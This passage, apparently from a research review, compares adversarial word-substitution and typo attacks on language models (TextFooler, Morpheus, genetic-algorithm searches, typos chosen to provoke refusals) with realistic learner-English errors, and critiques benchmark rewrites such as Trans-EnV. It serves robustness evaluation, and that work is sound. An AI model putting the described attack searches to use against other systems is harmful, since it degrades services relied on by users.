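How grammar affected these judgements is unclear. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammatical errors did not make a text more suspicious, but their table may show the opposite. The questionnaire asked, "Does the text respect grammar rules?", and in the table 73.0% of attacked texts under "no" were judged computer-altered, compared with 44.6% under "yes". If those headings are the participants' answers, participants suspected ungrammatical texts more often, and real learner writing might fail the same test.

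Text written by people can look unnatural too. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowdworkers in Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom to carry out the attack themselves. The workers tried to make a classifier misjudge film reviews by replacing single words, without adding or deleting any, and saw the classifier's response after each attempt. They were told to preserve the meaning and grammar.

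The workers succeeded on 48.8% of 170 reviews, and TextFooler on 99.4%. Independent raters found that only 58% of the workers' successful reviews kept their original sentiment, compared with 93% of TextFooler's. Among successful reviews that kept their sentiment, the raters' naturalness scores did not differ significantly between the workers and any of the four attack programs in the study. LanguageTool found added grammatical errors in 34.7% of the workers' reviews. For the programs, that share ranged from 22.4% to 92.4%, with TextFooler at 56.5%.

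In one review, a worker changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the simplest movies", and TextFooler changed it to "one of the neatest movies". Both phrases are odd because each replacement had to be a single word that preserved the meaning but misled the classifier. Although the workers wrote every replacement themselves, they were choosing words to meet these constraints, so their reviews are no better a sample of what users write than TextFooler's.

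### Looking human and looking like a learner

These four studies mostly tested whether attacked text could pass for human writing, and none compared it with a learner corpus. Passing for human matters to someone defending a spam filter, because an attacker wants to avoid a reader's suspicion. A tester who wants to know how a model serves learners needs to compare the text with learners' writing, and the two tests may give different results. A fluent paraphrase looks human but contains no learner errors, while a beginner's sentence with four errors may look machine-generated.

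*Wronging a Right* (2018) used machine translation systems to turn correct sentences into incorrect ones, as training data for error detection. Annotators labelled samples of the output, and the paper compared their errors with those in FCE, a corpus of learner writing. Spelling accounted for 11% of the errors in FCE but only 1% to 4% in the synthetic samples. Of the errors that involved a particular part of speech, 13% were noun errors in FCE, compared with 35% to 43% in the synthetic text. The systems had been trained on FCE itself, so training on learner text doesn't guarantee that the output will have the same mix of errors.

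In *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring*, Nguyen (2026) trained a language model to write essays with learner errors, then compared them with real essays at the same proficiency level or score. He measured the number of errors per 100 words and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets' shares of error types, which summarises the differences in those shares as a single number. The same measures can be used to check an attack's output.

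### Testing an attack against learner text

#### Labelling the edits

The tester first uses the same tool to label the edits in the attacked text and the human writing. ERRANT can label attacked text by treating the clean original of each sentence as its correction. Using a separate tool is safer than relying on labels from the program that produced the errors, since Nguyen found that his generator sometimes mislabelled its own errors.

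This shortcut counts some changes that aren't errors. ERRANT would label the change from "contrived" to "engineered", though a teacher would probably accept either word. To count only errors, the tester can mix samples of both texts, have the same people correct them without knowing which is which, and run ERRANT on the corrections. The two texts should also be of the same kind. If a program alters text without attacking a particular model, the tester can run it on corrected versions of the learners' essays, so that the topics and sentence structures match.

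ERRANT's "other" category needs to be examined separately because, according to *Classifying Syntactic Errors in Learner Language*, it contains most errors in sentence structure. Two texts could have equal shares of "other" errors even if those errors are quite different. It also helps to keep ERRANT's prefixes, which distinguish missing and unnecessary words from replaced ones.

#### Comparing the error types

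Let $p_i$ be the share of error type $i$ in the learner text, $q_i$ its share in the attacked text, and $m_i$ the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

A type with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two texts have no error type in common. A simpler measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares $p_i$ with $q_i$ directly and becomes infinite if the attack never produces one of the learners' error types. Averaging the shares first avoids this.

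The following example uses invented figures for a group of learners and an attack that substitutes synonyms. The last column is the sum of the two terms for each type.

| Error type (invented figures) | Learners | Attack | Contribution to JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 25% | 0% | 0.125 |
| Preposition | 20% | 5% | 0.035 |
| Verb form, tense or agreement | 25% | 20% | 0.002 |
| Spelling | 10% | 5% | 0.006 |
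| Word choice | 20% | 70% | 0.106 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.274 |

For determiners, the average share is 12.5%. The learners' term is $\frac{1}{2} \times 0.25 \times \log_2(0.25/0.125) = 0.125$, and the attack's term is zero. Determiners and word choice together account for 84% of the total, so the tester would need to fix those two categories. The verb errors match well, so a tester who looked only at those would wrongly conclude that the attack resembles learner writing.

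There is no general threshold for a good match. Even two samples from the same learners will differ by chance. If the samples contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ independent edits of $k$ types, and no type is very rare, their expected divergence is roughly

$$\frac{k-1}{8 \ln 2}\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)$$

With 25 types and 100 edits in each sample, this is about 0.09, and with 1,000 edits in each, it is about 0.009. Most of Nguyen's values were below 0.25, and those for FCE were mostly below 0.10. The higher values occurred mainly at the extremes of the proficiency scale, where he had the fewest essays, so some of that divergence may be due to chance.

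Writers repeat their own errors, so real edits aren't independent and the formula gives too low a figure. A better baseline is the divergence between two random groups of learners, with each person's texts kept in the same group. Repeating the split many times shows how much variation to expect. Another reference is the divergence between learners with different first languages. If an attack's output diverges more from Japanese speakers' English than Spanish speakers' English does, it is a poor imitation of Japanese speakers' English.

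#### Comparing the amount and position of errors

The divergence depends only on the proportions of error types, so an attack could match the learners' proportions exactly while changing half the words. The tester should therefore also compare edit rates and the shares of sentences with no edits, one edit or several. Suppose the edit rate is 12% for the invented learners and 17% for the attack. The attacked text then has about 40% more edits per word, in addition to the wrong mix of error types.

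Unlike a learner's edit rate, an adversarial attack's edit rate depends on the model being tested, because the attack keeps changing words until the model fails. On a set of news articles, TextFooler changed an average of 15.2% of the words when attacking an older type of neural network and 22.0% when attacking BERT. More robust models are therefore tested on more heavily altered text.

Position matters because attacks target the words that most affect a model's prediction. Jin and colleagues measured the effect by making TextFooler choose words at random while changing the same proportion of them. BERT's accuracy on short film reviews fell from 86.0% to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the original attack. The random version still picked the most harmful synonym for each word, so the choice of position accounted for more than three quarters of the original loss. Li and colleagues found a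 similar contrast for TextBugger. Modifying 10% of the words at random changed a classifier's answer in under 3% of cases, while the targeted attack succeeded in 80% to 95%, usually with fewer changes.

To compare where edits fall, the tester can calculate the importance score $I_w$ for every word in the clean or corrected text and find the share of edits that fall on the most important tenth. Learners' errors need the corrected text because a word the learner left out has a position only there. If errors were unrelated to importance, about 10% of edits would fall on these words. The learners' share might be lower, since many of their errors involve articles, which seldom decide an answer. If the shares were 6% for the learners and 60% for the attack (again, invented figures), the attack would overstate the harm to learners even if its error types and edit rate matched theirs.

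## Generating learner errors: drawn at random or chosen to do harm

Researchers can measure how much the choice of errors matters by adding the same kinds of error to a test once at random and once by searching for the most harmful ones. The clearest comparisons come from two 2020 studies, one of wrong word endings and one of eight error types from a learner corpus. A 2021 study drew all its errors at random and varied their number. These studies tested models far weaker than current ones, so their scores are out of date, but few later studies compare the two methods as directly.

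### Wrong word endings

Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020), in *It's Morphin' Time!*, chose word endings for the Morpheus attack because second-language speakers often get them wrong. The attack goes through a question from the first word to the last, and at each noun, verb or adjective it does the following:

1. It lists the word's other forms, keeping to the same part of speech. The noun "duck" can become "ducks" but not "ducked".
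2. It puts each form into the question and measures the model's loss.
3. It keeps the form that raises the loss most, or the original if none does, and moves on with that change in place.

The attack stops as soon as the model scores zero on the question. If it reaches the last word without success, it makes one more pass in the opposite direction. Most English words have fewer than five forms, so for a question with five nouns, verbs and adjectives in total, each pass runs the model about 20 times.

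The question about the suspended team has five such words. Morpheus left "suspended" and "team" alone and changed the other three ("When are the suspended team schedule to returned?"), and the model's answer changed from "2018" to "no answer".

The question comes from SQuAD 2.0, a benchmark in which the model either picks the answer out of a passage or replies that the passage has no answer. The table gives F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of the correct one, for the questions that have answers. For the random column, a program replaced every noun, verb and adjective with a randomly chosen form of the same word. SpanBERT is a variant of BERT, and SQuAD 1.1 is an earlier version of the benchmark in which every question has an answer.

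| Model and training data | Clean | Random endings | Searched endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT, SQuAD 2.0 | 88.5 | 84.9 | 69.5 |
| BERT, SQuAD 2.0 | 81.2 | 74.1 | 57.5 |
| SpanBERT, SQuAD 1.1 | 91.9 | 91.6 | 82.9 |
| BERT, SQuAD 1.1 | 93.1 | 90.9 | 82.8 |

SpanBERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 lost 3.6 points when word endings were chosen at random and 19 points when a search chose them to do harm. The score under search can also hide differences between models. Of the two models trained on SQuAD 1.1, BERT lost 2.2 points to random endings and SpanBERT lost 0.3, but the search lowered their scores by similar amounts (10.4 and 9.0 points).

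Even the random column probably overstates the harm from learners' wrong endings, because the program drew a new form for every noun, verb and adjective. The edit rates and error types in learner corpora imply that learners get the ending wrong in roughly one to three words out of a hundred.

Part of the performance loss also comes from the task. The search reduced both models' performance about twice as much when they were trained on SQuAD 2.0, which includes a "no answer" option. Tan and colleagues suggest that this option takes up space between the possible answers, so a small change in wording can make the model decline to answer. Testers who use such a benchmark should count wrong answers and "no answer" responses separately.

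Much of the harm from Morpheus's search is specific to the model it targeted. SpanBERT (trained on SQuAD 2.0) scored between 77.9 and 82.0 on questions that Morpheus had altered to mislead one of three other models. These drops in score were between a third and just over half as large as the drop on questions altered to mislead SpanBERT itself.

#### Could a learner have written it?

To check whether the altered sentences were plausible, Tan and colleagues sampled 130 from each of two datasets, using only sentences that had badly damaged a model's output. Three crowdworkers judged each one. A separate group of native speakers from the United States rated them too. The results for the SQuAD questions were:

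| Who could have written the question? | US native speakers | Unrestricted raters |
|---|---|---|
| A native speaker | 11.6% | 22.8% |
| An experienced L2 speaker | 42.8% | 53.6% |
| A beginner | 31.8% | 17.2% |
| No human | 13.8% | 6.4% |

Most raters in both groups thought a person could have written the questions. The form listed L2 speakers and beginners as possible answers so that raters would consider them, but someone who sees a strange sentence and the option "beginner" may well choose it. The raters also saw no real learner sentences for comparison, and they judged whether a learner could write the question, not how often one would.

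The unrestricted raters were more lenient, perhaps because many spoke English as a second language. Tan and colleagues suggest that such raters recognise errors typical of their own first language and are more forgiving of others. Nearly half of the implausible sentences (48%) had "am" or "been" in place of "is" or "are", so a tester could make the attack more believable just by forbidding those changes.

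The researchers acknowledge that Morpheus finds the errors that mislead the target model, not the distribution of real L2 errors, and that some of its output is unrealistic as a result. Their counts of word forms support this. The altered questions differed most from the originals in their numbers of singular nouns, plural nouns and "-ing" forms. Plurals and "-ing" forms are uncommon in the original questions, and the researchers conjecture that the attack succeeds by putting endings where the model rarely saw them in training. The errors would then follow the gaps in the model's training data. (The researchers also used these counts to generate training examples that made the models more robust.)

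#### Endings in real learners' text

Jayanthi and Pratapa (2021), in *A Study of Morphological Robustness of Neural Machine Translation*, adapted Morpheus to systems that translate into English. Their program makes 50 versions of each sentence with randomly chosen word endings and keeps the version that lowers the BLEU score most. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. On news text, the score of a strong Russian system fell from 38.3 to 18.5, and that of a German system fell from 48.4 to 33.4.

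They then tested the same systems on essays by learners of Russian and German. They corrected every error except the wrong word forms, translated the result, and compared it with the system's translation of the fully corrected essay. A system whose translations were unaffected by the errors would score 100. The scores were 85.8 for Russian and 89.6 for German. The researchers read some of the translations and found that the changed wording justified most of the differences.

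The real errors seem to have done much less damage than the attack, but these figures don't give an exact ratio, because the first pair compares the output with a human translation and the second with the system's own translation. The amounts of error also differ. In a separate experiment on transcripts of talks, the attack changed a median of five words per Russian sentence, while only 6.4% of the words in the Russian learner corpus need an edit of any kind.

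Because the program scores all 50 versions, the study can also compare the harm from the same type of error when the program chose it and when it didn't. The table shows the average drop in a sentence's translation score per changed word.

| Type of wrong ending | In the most harmful version | In all versions tried |
|---|---|---|
| Czech noun, wrong case | 6.9% | 0.8% |
| German noun, wrong number | 5.7% | 1.3% |
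| Russian noun, wrong case | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Russian verb, wrong tense | 6.6% | 1.6% |

Picking the worst of 50 scores tends to give a high number even by chance, so some of this difference may be noise. But the error type is the same in both columns, so type alone can't explain how much harm an error does. Jayanthi and Pratapa conclude that the harm depends on which words contain the errors.

Some of the harm comes from the attack changing a sentence's meaning rather than from the system failing. In one Russian sentence, the attack gave "coach" the ending of an object and "player" the ending of a subject, so the sentence now meant that the player supported the coach. The system translated this correctly but scored badly because the expected translation hadn't changed. Changing an English ending rarely reverses who did what to whom, though it can change whether a question is about one thing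 or several.

### Eight error types from a learner corpus

Morpheus can produce only wrong endings. *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors* (Yin, Long and colleagues, 2020) covers a wider range, using eight common error types from NUCLE, the corpus of Singapore undergraduates' essays. For each type, it builds a "confusion set", a list of words or forms that the program can exchange for one another.

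| Error type | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Article or determiner | Swaps, drops or adds "a", "an" or "the" |
| Preposition | Swaps, drops or adds a word such as "on" or "at" |
| Linking word | Swaps, drops or adds a word such as "but" or "which" |
| Noun number | Makes a singular noun plural, or the reverse |
| Subject-verb agreement | Adds or removes the "-s" of "she works" |
| Verb form | Puts the verb into another tense or participle |
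| Word choice | Uses one of ten synonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary |
| Word order | Swaps an adverb with a neighbouring adjective, participle or verb like "can" |

To add an error at random, the program draws an error type according to its frequency in NUCLE, then picks a random place in the sentence where that type is possible. For articles, prepositions and linking words, it chooses the replacement word according to how often the students made that substitution. For verb forms and synonyms, all the options are equally likely.

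The search instead considers every substitution in every confusion set, however rarely the students made it, and looks for those that change the model's prediction. Yin and colleagues tried three search methods. Greedy search ranks the words by how much the model depends on them, as TextFooler does, and makes the most harmful change to each in turn. Beam search works the same way but keeps the five best partly altered sentences instead of one. The genetic algorithm keeps 60 altered versions of the sentence and repeatedly combines and modifies the most harmful ones. In every condition, the program could change at most 15% of the words, and the researchers altered only examples the model had got right.

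Across four models and four classification tasks, random errors flipped between 2% and 10% of these predictions, and errors chosen by search flipped between 20% and 81%. The table shows the results for RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained on ten times as much text. The task, MRPC, is to decide whether two news sentences mean the same thing. The program altered only the first sentence.

| How the program chose the errors | Correct predictions flipped | Words changed |
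|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.0% | 14.5% |
| Greedy search | 20.5% | 8.1% |
| Beam search | 20.7% | 8.1% |
| Genetic algorithm | 38.9% | 9.2% |

The altered sentences have 22 words on average, so the random method changed about three words in each and the genetic algorithm about two. RoBERTa was right on 89.9% of the clean pairs. Random errors would lower that to $0.899 \times (1 - 0.030)$, or about 87%, and the genetic algorithm's errors to about 55%.

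For each percent of words changed, random errors flipped 0.2% of the predictions and the genetic algorithm's errors flipped 4.2%, about 20 times as many. Part of this difference arises because the genetic algorithm stops as soon as the prediction changes, while the random method keeps adding errors until it is close to the limit.

The random errors were also denser than real ones. They covered 14.5% of the words, while Yin and colleagues put the rate in NUCLE at about 6%. If the harm is proportional to the error rate, only a little over 1% of RoBERTa's predictions on this task would flip at NUCLE's rate.

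The genetic algorithm flipped nearly twice as many predictions as the greedy search while choosing from the same substitutions. A score obtained by searching for harmful errors therefore depends on how thorough the search was as well as on the model, and a better search might have found more failures. The genetic algorithm can also shrink the differences between models. In film review classification, it flipped between 56% and 60% of each of the four models' predictions. Random errors flipped 3.5% of RoBERTa's predictions and 5.8% of those of InferSent, an older model, which is a much larger relative difference.

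#### How the search changes the mix of errors

The search started from real learner errors, but its output was unrealistic because it used some error types far more often than learners do. In NUCLE, determiner errors are more than four times as common as agreement errors under ERRANT's labels. In its successful attacks on BERT in three of the tasks, the greedy search used agreement errors more than twice as often as determiner errors, and word choice made up 45% of all changes.

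Yin and colleagues conclude that word choice is the most harmful type of error. That may be true, but the count also reflects how many substitutions the program could try, which was ten synonyms for a word but only one other form for a noun's number. Dividing the harm by the number of substitutions tried would separate the two explanations.

The synonyms also produced some of the least learner-like text. In one example, "compared with" became "liken with", "week" became "workweek" and "June 15" became "Junes 15". Two of the researchers labelled 200 successfully attacked examples themselves, and the attack left their own answer unchanged in about 88% of cases. In the other 12% or so, the model may have been right to change its prediction. (Some of that 12% is ordinary disagreement, since people don't always agree on the clean examples either.)

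### Whether the amount matters more than the mix

KaziText, the program that Náplava and colleagues built to insert errors into clean text, never consults the model under test. It works from a profile of a group of writers, such as learners of Czech or native speakers of English:

1. From the group's corrected texts, it counts how often each of eight kinds of change occurs. These are accents, capital letters, spelling, prefixes and suffixes, punctuation, spaces, word order, and common substitutions such as "a" for "the".
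2. It measures how much the edit rate varies from sentence to sentence.
3. The tester chooses an average edit rate, and the program scales the probabilities to match it.
4. For each clean sentence, the program draws an edit rate for that sentence and then inserts errors at that rate.

The second and fourth steps prevent the errors from spreading too evenly across sentences. But the program draws a new rate for every sentence and uses one mix of errors for the whole group, so it doesn't simulate individual writers who repeat their own errors.

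The researchers ran tools for grammatical analysis, name recognition and Czech–English translation on text with up to 30% of its words edited. Performance fell roughly linearly as the edit rate rose, and was similar across error profiles at the same edit rate. For example, native Czech speakers and learners of Czech make different errors, but the translation system did about equally badly on both. Náplava and colleagues concluded that the amount of noise is "far more important than the distribution of error types".

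Their own results include exceptions. Name recognition depends heavily on capital letters, and lowercasing all of an English text reduced the F1 score from 91.7 to 49.0. The same change lowered the score by only nine points in German, where every noun is capitalized and capitals are less useful for identifying names. Removing all accents from Czech text lowered the translation score by about 10 BLEU points.

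A simple model accounts for both the straight lines and the exceptions. Let $n$ be the number of errors in a text, $q_t$ the share of errors of type $t$, and $\bar{h}_t$ the average loss from one error of that type in a random place. If each error does its harm independently of the others, then

$$\text{average loss} \approx n \sum_t q_t \bar{h}_t$$

With a fixed mix of errors, the loss is proportional to the number of errors, $n$, and the mix affects only the slope. Suppose that an article error lowers the score by 0.2 points on average and a spelling error by 0.4 (invented figures). A text then loses 0.26 points per error if 70% of its errors involve articles and the rest spelling, and 0.30 if the two types are equally common. This change in the mix raises the loss by 15%, while doubling the number of errors raises it by 100%. The mix is important only when one type does far more harm than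 the rest, as lower-case letters do in name recognition.

A search replaces the averages $\bar{h}_t$ with the harm from the worst errors it can find, which is why Yin and colleagues could flip 13 times as many predictions while changing fewer words. The KaziText result is consistent with this because Náplava and colleagues placed all their errors at random, which kept the harm per error close to average. The number of errors may largely determine the average loss, but the worst case depends on which words the errors fall on and which wrong form each word takes.

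The number of errors still matters in the worst case. When Yin and colleagues allowed their greedy search to change more words, its success rate also rose almost linearly, reaching about 70% on average when it changed around 20% of the words. The rise was much steeper than it would be for random errors.

The assumption that errors act independently is only approximately true. Tan and colleagues tried a version of Morpheus that chose each ending independently of the other changes. It lowered SpanBERT's score to 74.4, while the step-by-step version lowered it to 69.5, so some of the harm came from combinations of errors. Liu and colleagues found that simulated learner English and typos also interact in newer models. On open-ended tasks, unlike on MMLU, the two together sometimes did more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

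### Evidence from newer models

The difference between random errors and errors chosen by search persisted in the first generation of chatbots. In *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) added four typos to questions on mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. Their attack finds the words that most influence the model's output, generates a batch of typos in them, and keeps the one that most raises the probability of the reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." It does this once for each of the four typos. The table shows average accuracy over three benchmarks.

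| Model | Clean | Four random typos | Four searched typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 47.5% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 45.3% | 45.0% | 37.0% |
| Vicuna-33B | 49.8% | 49.2% | 40.1% |

Random typos lowered these models' scores by 0.3 to 2.6 points, while typos chosen by search lowered them by 8 to 12. Typos found by attacking another model still lowered Vicuna-33B's score about 16 times as much as random ones. The loss also grew with the number of typos. On a set of school math problems, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 43.7% to 38.6% with one typo chosen by search, and to 19.2% with eight.

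#### When real misspellings do more harm than searched ones

A later test seems to reverse this result. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* tested six open models, including versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, on ready-made questions from Gan and colleagues and on questions full of misspellings from Wikipedia's edit histories. It reports that the Wikipedia misspellings lowered accuracy by about 8% on average, more than any other change in the study. The searched typos from Gan and colleagues did only slightly more harm than light random punctuation.

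The misspelled questions contain far more errors than the FCE exam answers. In one question, which includes the words "The eats three por breakfast every morning Rand bakes muffins por heir friends", about two fifths of the words are wrong, compared with an edit rate of 11.5% in the exam answers. "She" has become "The", so it is no longer clear who eats the eggs. The model's answer had the ducks eating them, left out the eggs used for baking, and gave a total of 26 instead of 18.

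Each misspelling in that question may have come from a person, but hardly anyone would make so many at once. The typos found by search were few, and the researchers did not search again for typos that would harm the newer models. The reversal is therefore to be expected if more errors do more harm and typos chosen to harm one model do much less harm to others. It doesn't show that realistic errors are more harmful than searched ones.

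#### Error types in newer models

The claim that the mix of errors hardly matters looks weaker for newer models. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) added several kinds of error to the instruction in a translation prompt, but not to the text being translated. They tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. To compare the kinds of error fairly, they measured how much each altered instruction differed from the original in its letters and in its meaning, as estimated by another model.

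Replacing letters at random did the most harm on average. Misspellings modelled on those of real writers, such as "Tranzlate", came next. Phrasing typical of beginners, such as "Make this text in German from English", had little effect. A tester who used random letters to stand in for learner English would have overestimated the harm. Zhao and colleagues found a similar difference between random typos and ones based on the keyboard.

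The instructions were short and the program never altered the names of the languages, so a model could often guess the task from what was left. This limits how far the result extends. The errors mostly led models to add unwanted text or answer in the wrong language, and had less effect on the quality of the translations themselves. Switching between four correctly written instructions also made more difference than most of the realistic errors, so someone testing with only one prompt could mistake the effect of a weak prompt for a weakness with learner English.

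Zhou and colleagues also found that better content and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and capital letters) in their writing requests improved the responses more than better vocabulary or grammar did. When they compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, better grammar went with slightly worse responses, which suggests that grammatical errors did little harm in these tasks. Grammar can matter in other tasks, since *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found that 12 of 13 categories of dialect grammar lowered accuracy on exam-style questions.

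The KaziText claim was about replacing one group's whole mix of errors with another's. Those mixes overlap, since every group makes spelling and punctuation errors, whereas the newer studies compare error types that have little in common. A tester can probably use a slightly inaccurate error profile, but not one that replaces grammatical errors with scrambled letters. None of these 2025 and 2026 studies searched for the learner errors that most harm the model under test, so they don't show how large the gap between random and searched errors is for current models.

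### Choosing a method for a test

To estimate how well a model serves learners, a tester should draw errors at random from a profile of those learners, without consulting the model. The profile needs realistic substitutions as well as realistic error types. When Yin's program drew errors at random, it produced error types in the right proportions, but its dictionary synonyms still included "liken" for "compared".

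To reflect differences between people, the program can draw one real person from the corpus, estimate an edit rate and a mix of errors from that person's essays, and use this profile for the whole test. Repeating the test with many profiles shows how much the score varies between writers. The corpus must contain enough text from each person to estimate a profile.

A tester who generates several random versions of each question can report both an average and a worst-case score. Jayanthi and Pratapa did this with uniformly random endings, which the tester would replace with realistic errors. The worst-case score depends on the number of versions, so a tester should report that number and keep it the same for every model.

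If the tester adds an adversarial search, it should keep to the learners' edit rate and exclude substitutions that learners rarely make. The tester should run the search separately against each model, because questions altered to mislead one model are less effective against others. The report should still include the average score alongside the result of the search.

Finally, the tester can test the model with random errors at several edit rates, such as half, the same as and double the corpus rate, because learners' prompts may contain more or fewer errors than their essays. Suppose a model loses 2 points when 6% of the words need editing and 4 points when 12% do. If a sample of real prompts later has an edit rate of 9%, the tester can estimate a loss of about 3 points without generating a new test, provided the mix of errors is similar.

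## Rewriting test questions into learner English

The error programs from 2020 and 2021 used fixed lists of words and endings. Newer tests often use a language model, which can rewrite whole sentences. The most extensive is Trans-EnV, which Lee and colleagues used to rewrite six benchmarks in the English of ten first-language groups at CEFR levels A and B, and in 18 dialects. Models did much worse on the rewritten questions. However, the pattern of scores suggests that many questions lost information needed to answer them, so part of the drop may be unrelated to how well models understand learners.

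### How Trans-EnV works

Trans-EnV lists features for each combination of first language and proficiency level. The features for each level come from the English Grammar Profile, which catalogues 1,222 things learners can do in English and the level at which they can do them. To imitate a writer at level A, the program removes constructions that learners master only at B or C, such as certain adjective phrases. In principle, this reproduces some of learners' avoidance of difficult constructions, which error counts miss.

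The features for the first language come from learner corpora. Lee and colleagues ran the grammar checker LanguageTool over texts from FCE, ICLE and EFCamDat and grouped the errors it found into 42 types. They then used statistical tests to find the types associated with each first language at each level, about ten on average. GPT-4 wrote a guideline for each feature, and a researcher in second-language acquisition reviewed them all. Each guideline starts with yes-or-no questions to decide whether the feature fits a sentence, then gives instructions for applying it.

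The program rewrites each question as follows:

1. A language model, Gemma 2 27B, replaces difficult words with easier synonyms. If more than 15% of the words are still above the target level, the program drops the question from the test.
2. The same model takes one feature from the list, in random order, and works through its guideline. If the feature doesn't fit the sentence, the model skips it.
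3. A second model, Llama 3.3 70B, checks whether the new version has kept the original meaning. If not, the program discards the change.
4. The program moves on to the next feature, starting from the last version that passed the check.

No step controls how often an error occurs. The model applies a feature in every sentence where it could occur, while real learners make most of their errors only some of the time. The statistical tests don't solve this problem, because they show that groups differ, not that the difference is large. With 248,202 samples from Portuguese speakers at level A, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant.

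The lists also differ from other research findings on first languages. Only the Japanese list includes leaving out a required article, although this error should also be typical of Russian and Mandarin speakers. LanguageTool may overlook many missing articles. Some features on the lists, such as "couple times" for "a couple of times", which appears for Arabic, French, German and Italian, will seldom fit a test question. More than 99% of the samples come from EFCamDat, which records nationality rather than first language.

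### Lower scores on every benchmark

Lee and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows the average of the seven models' published scores.

| Benchmark | Task | Original | Level A | Level B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 85.1% | 69.3% | 71.8% |
| ARC | School science questions | 95.6% | 84.5% | 84.1% |
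| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 75.2% | 67.5% | 68.2% |
| GSM8K | School math problems | 94.7% | 75.2% | 78.2% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the most plausible continuation | 87.1% | 78.0% | 79.6% |
| WinoGrande | Choosing which of two options fills a blank | 81.8% | 43.1% | 41.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop, on WinoGrande. It answered 91.1% of the original questions correctly and averaged 44.8% over the ten level A versions. The paper's headline figure, a decrease of "up to 46.3%", is this difference in percentage points.

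The paper also reports that learner English lowered scores by an average of 22.6 points on reasoning tasks (GSM8K, HellaSwag and WinoGrande) and 10.9 points on the three knowledge tasks. The claim that reasoning is more sensitive to learner English depends heavily on WinoGrande. Without it, the average loss on reasoning tasks is about 13 points.

The original and rewritten scores cover different sets of questions, because the rewritten sets exclude questions whose vocabulary the program couldn't simplify. At level A, this removed 48% of MMLU, 25% of WinoGrande and 8% of GSM8K. The effect on the WinoGrande result is small, since even if Gemini had answered every excluded question correctly in its original form, its original accuracy on the remaining 945 questions would have been 88%. The same worst-case calculation for MMLU gives 82%, so the choice of questions could account for over half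 of Gemini's 15-point loss there. If the excluded questions were harder than the rest, the loss on the remaining questions would be larger than 15 points. A tester can avoid this uncertainty by scoring the original versions of only the remaining questions.

### Do the rewritten questions still have an answer?

Lee and colleagues attribute the lower scores to weaknesses in the models. The rewriting may instead have broken many of the questions, but this is an inference from their published tables, not a finding of the paper.

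#### Scores below chance on WinoGrande

Random guessing would get about half of the WinoGrande questions right, because each has two options. All seven models averaged less than that at both levels, with scores between 38.5% and 47.4% at level A. Guessing on all 945 questions would give a score within about three points of 50% in 19 out of 20 tests. A misaligned column in the table is unlikely to be the cause of the low averages, since the original scores match those in the paper's dialect table. The low averages also appear in the preprint by Lee and colleagues, where they differ by only a few tenths of a point.

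The scoring rule may explain the scores below 50%. The prompt let models guess or reply "none of the above" if no option matched, and that reply presumably counted as wrong. A model that found the English difficult could still guess, but one that often saw no matching option could score below 50%. If Gemini kept its original accuracy on intact questions and got no credit for broken ones, the share of broken questions would be $1 - 44.8/91.1$, or 51%. The same calculation for the other six models gives between 42% and 53%. These figures are rough because a model may also reject the options of an intact question that it finds confusing.

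The grammatical features probably didn't cause most of this drop in accuracy. Trans-EnV applied 1.1 features per WinoGrande question for French speakers at level A and 3.6 for Spanish speakers, but Gemini scored 45% on both versions. It scored 68% on the Newfoundland English version, which has 7.6 features per question. The most likely cause is vocabulary replacement, which is applied to learner versions but not dialect versions. This step might replace a noun that is also one of the answer options, or fill in the blank.

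Two other results suggest that changes in vocabulary lower scores. When Lee and colleagues reduced the maximum share of difficult words in TruthfulQA questions from 25% to 5%, Llama 3.3 70B's score fell by 3.2 to 3.6 points. They suggest that the extra replacements may have damaged meaning or coherence. They also rewrote IFEval, a set of instructions with conditions that a program can check, such as a required keyword. Llama's score fell from 88.4% to about 67% at level A and 77% at level B, and within each level it hardly varied between the five first languages tested. If the rewriting replaces a required keyword, a model that follows the new instruction will fail the check for the original keyword.

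Rewritten test questions can need a lot of repair. For *WinoWhat*, a second rewriting of WinoGrande, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) had five language models paraphrase each sentence so that the blank came at the end. They read the paraphrases and chose the best one for each sentence, but still had to correct 433 of the 1,267 by hand, about a third. Six Llama 2 and Gemma 2 models then scored between 6 and 11 points lower on the paraphrases than on the originals, and none fell below 56%. The comparison with Trans-EnV is imperfect because Gevers and colleagues measured which option a model assigned the higher probability, so the models couldn't reject both. Moving the blank may also require more repair than changing the vocabulary.

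#### A shared ceiling on GSM8K

GSM8K questions have no answer options, so a model that can't work out the answer will rarely guess the right number. The table compares two models at level A. DeepSeek-R1-70B is a Llama model trained on the output of a DeepSeek reasoning model.

| Version | Features applied per question | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 96.1% | 91.1% |
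| French | 1.2 | 86.1% | 85.3% |
| Italian | 1.2 | 86.6% | 85.3% |
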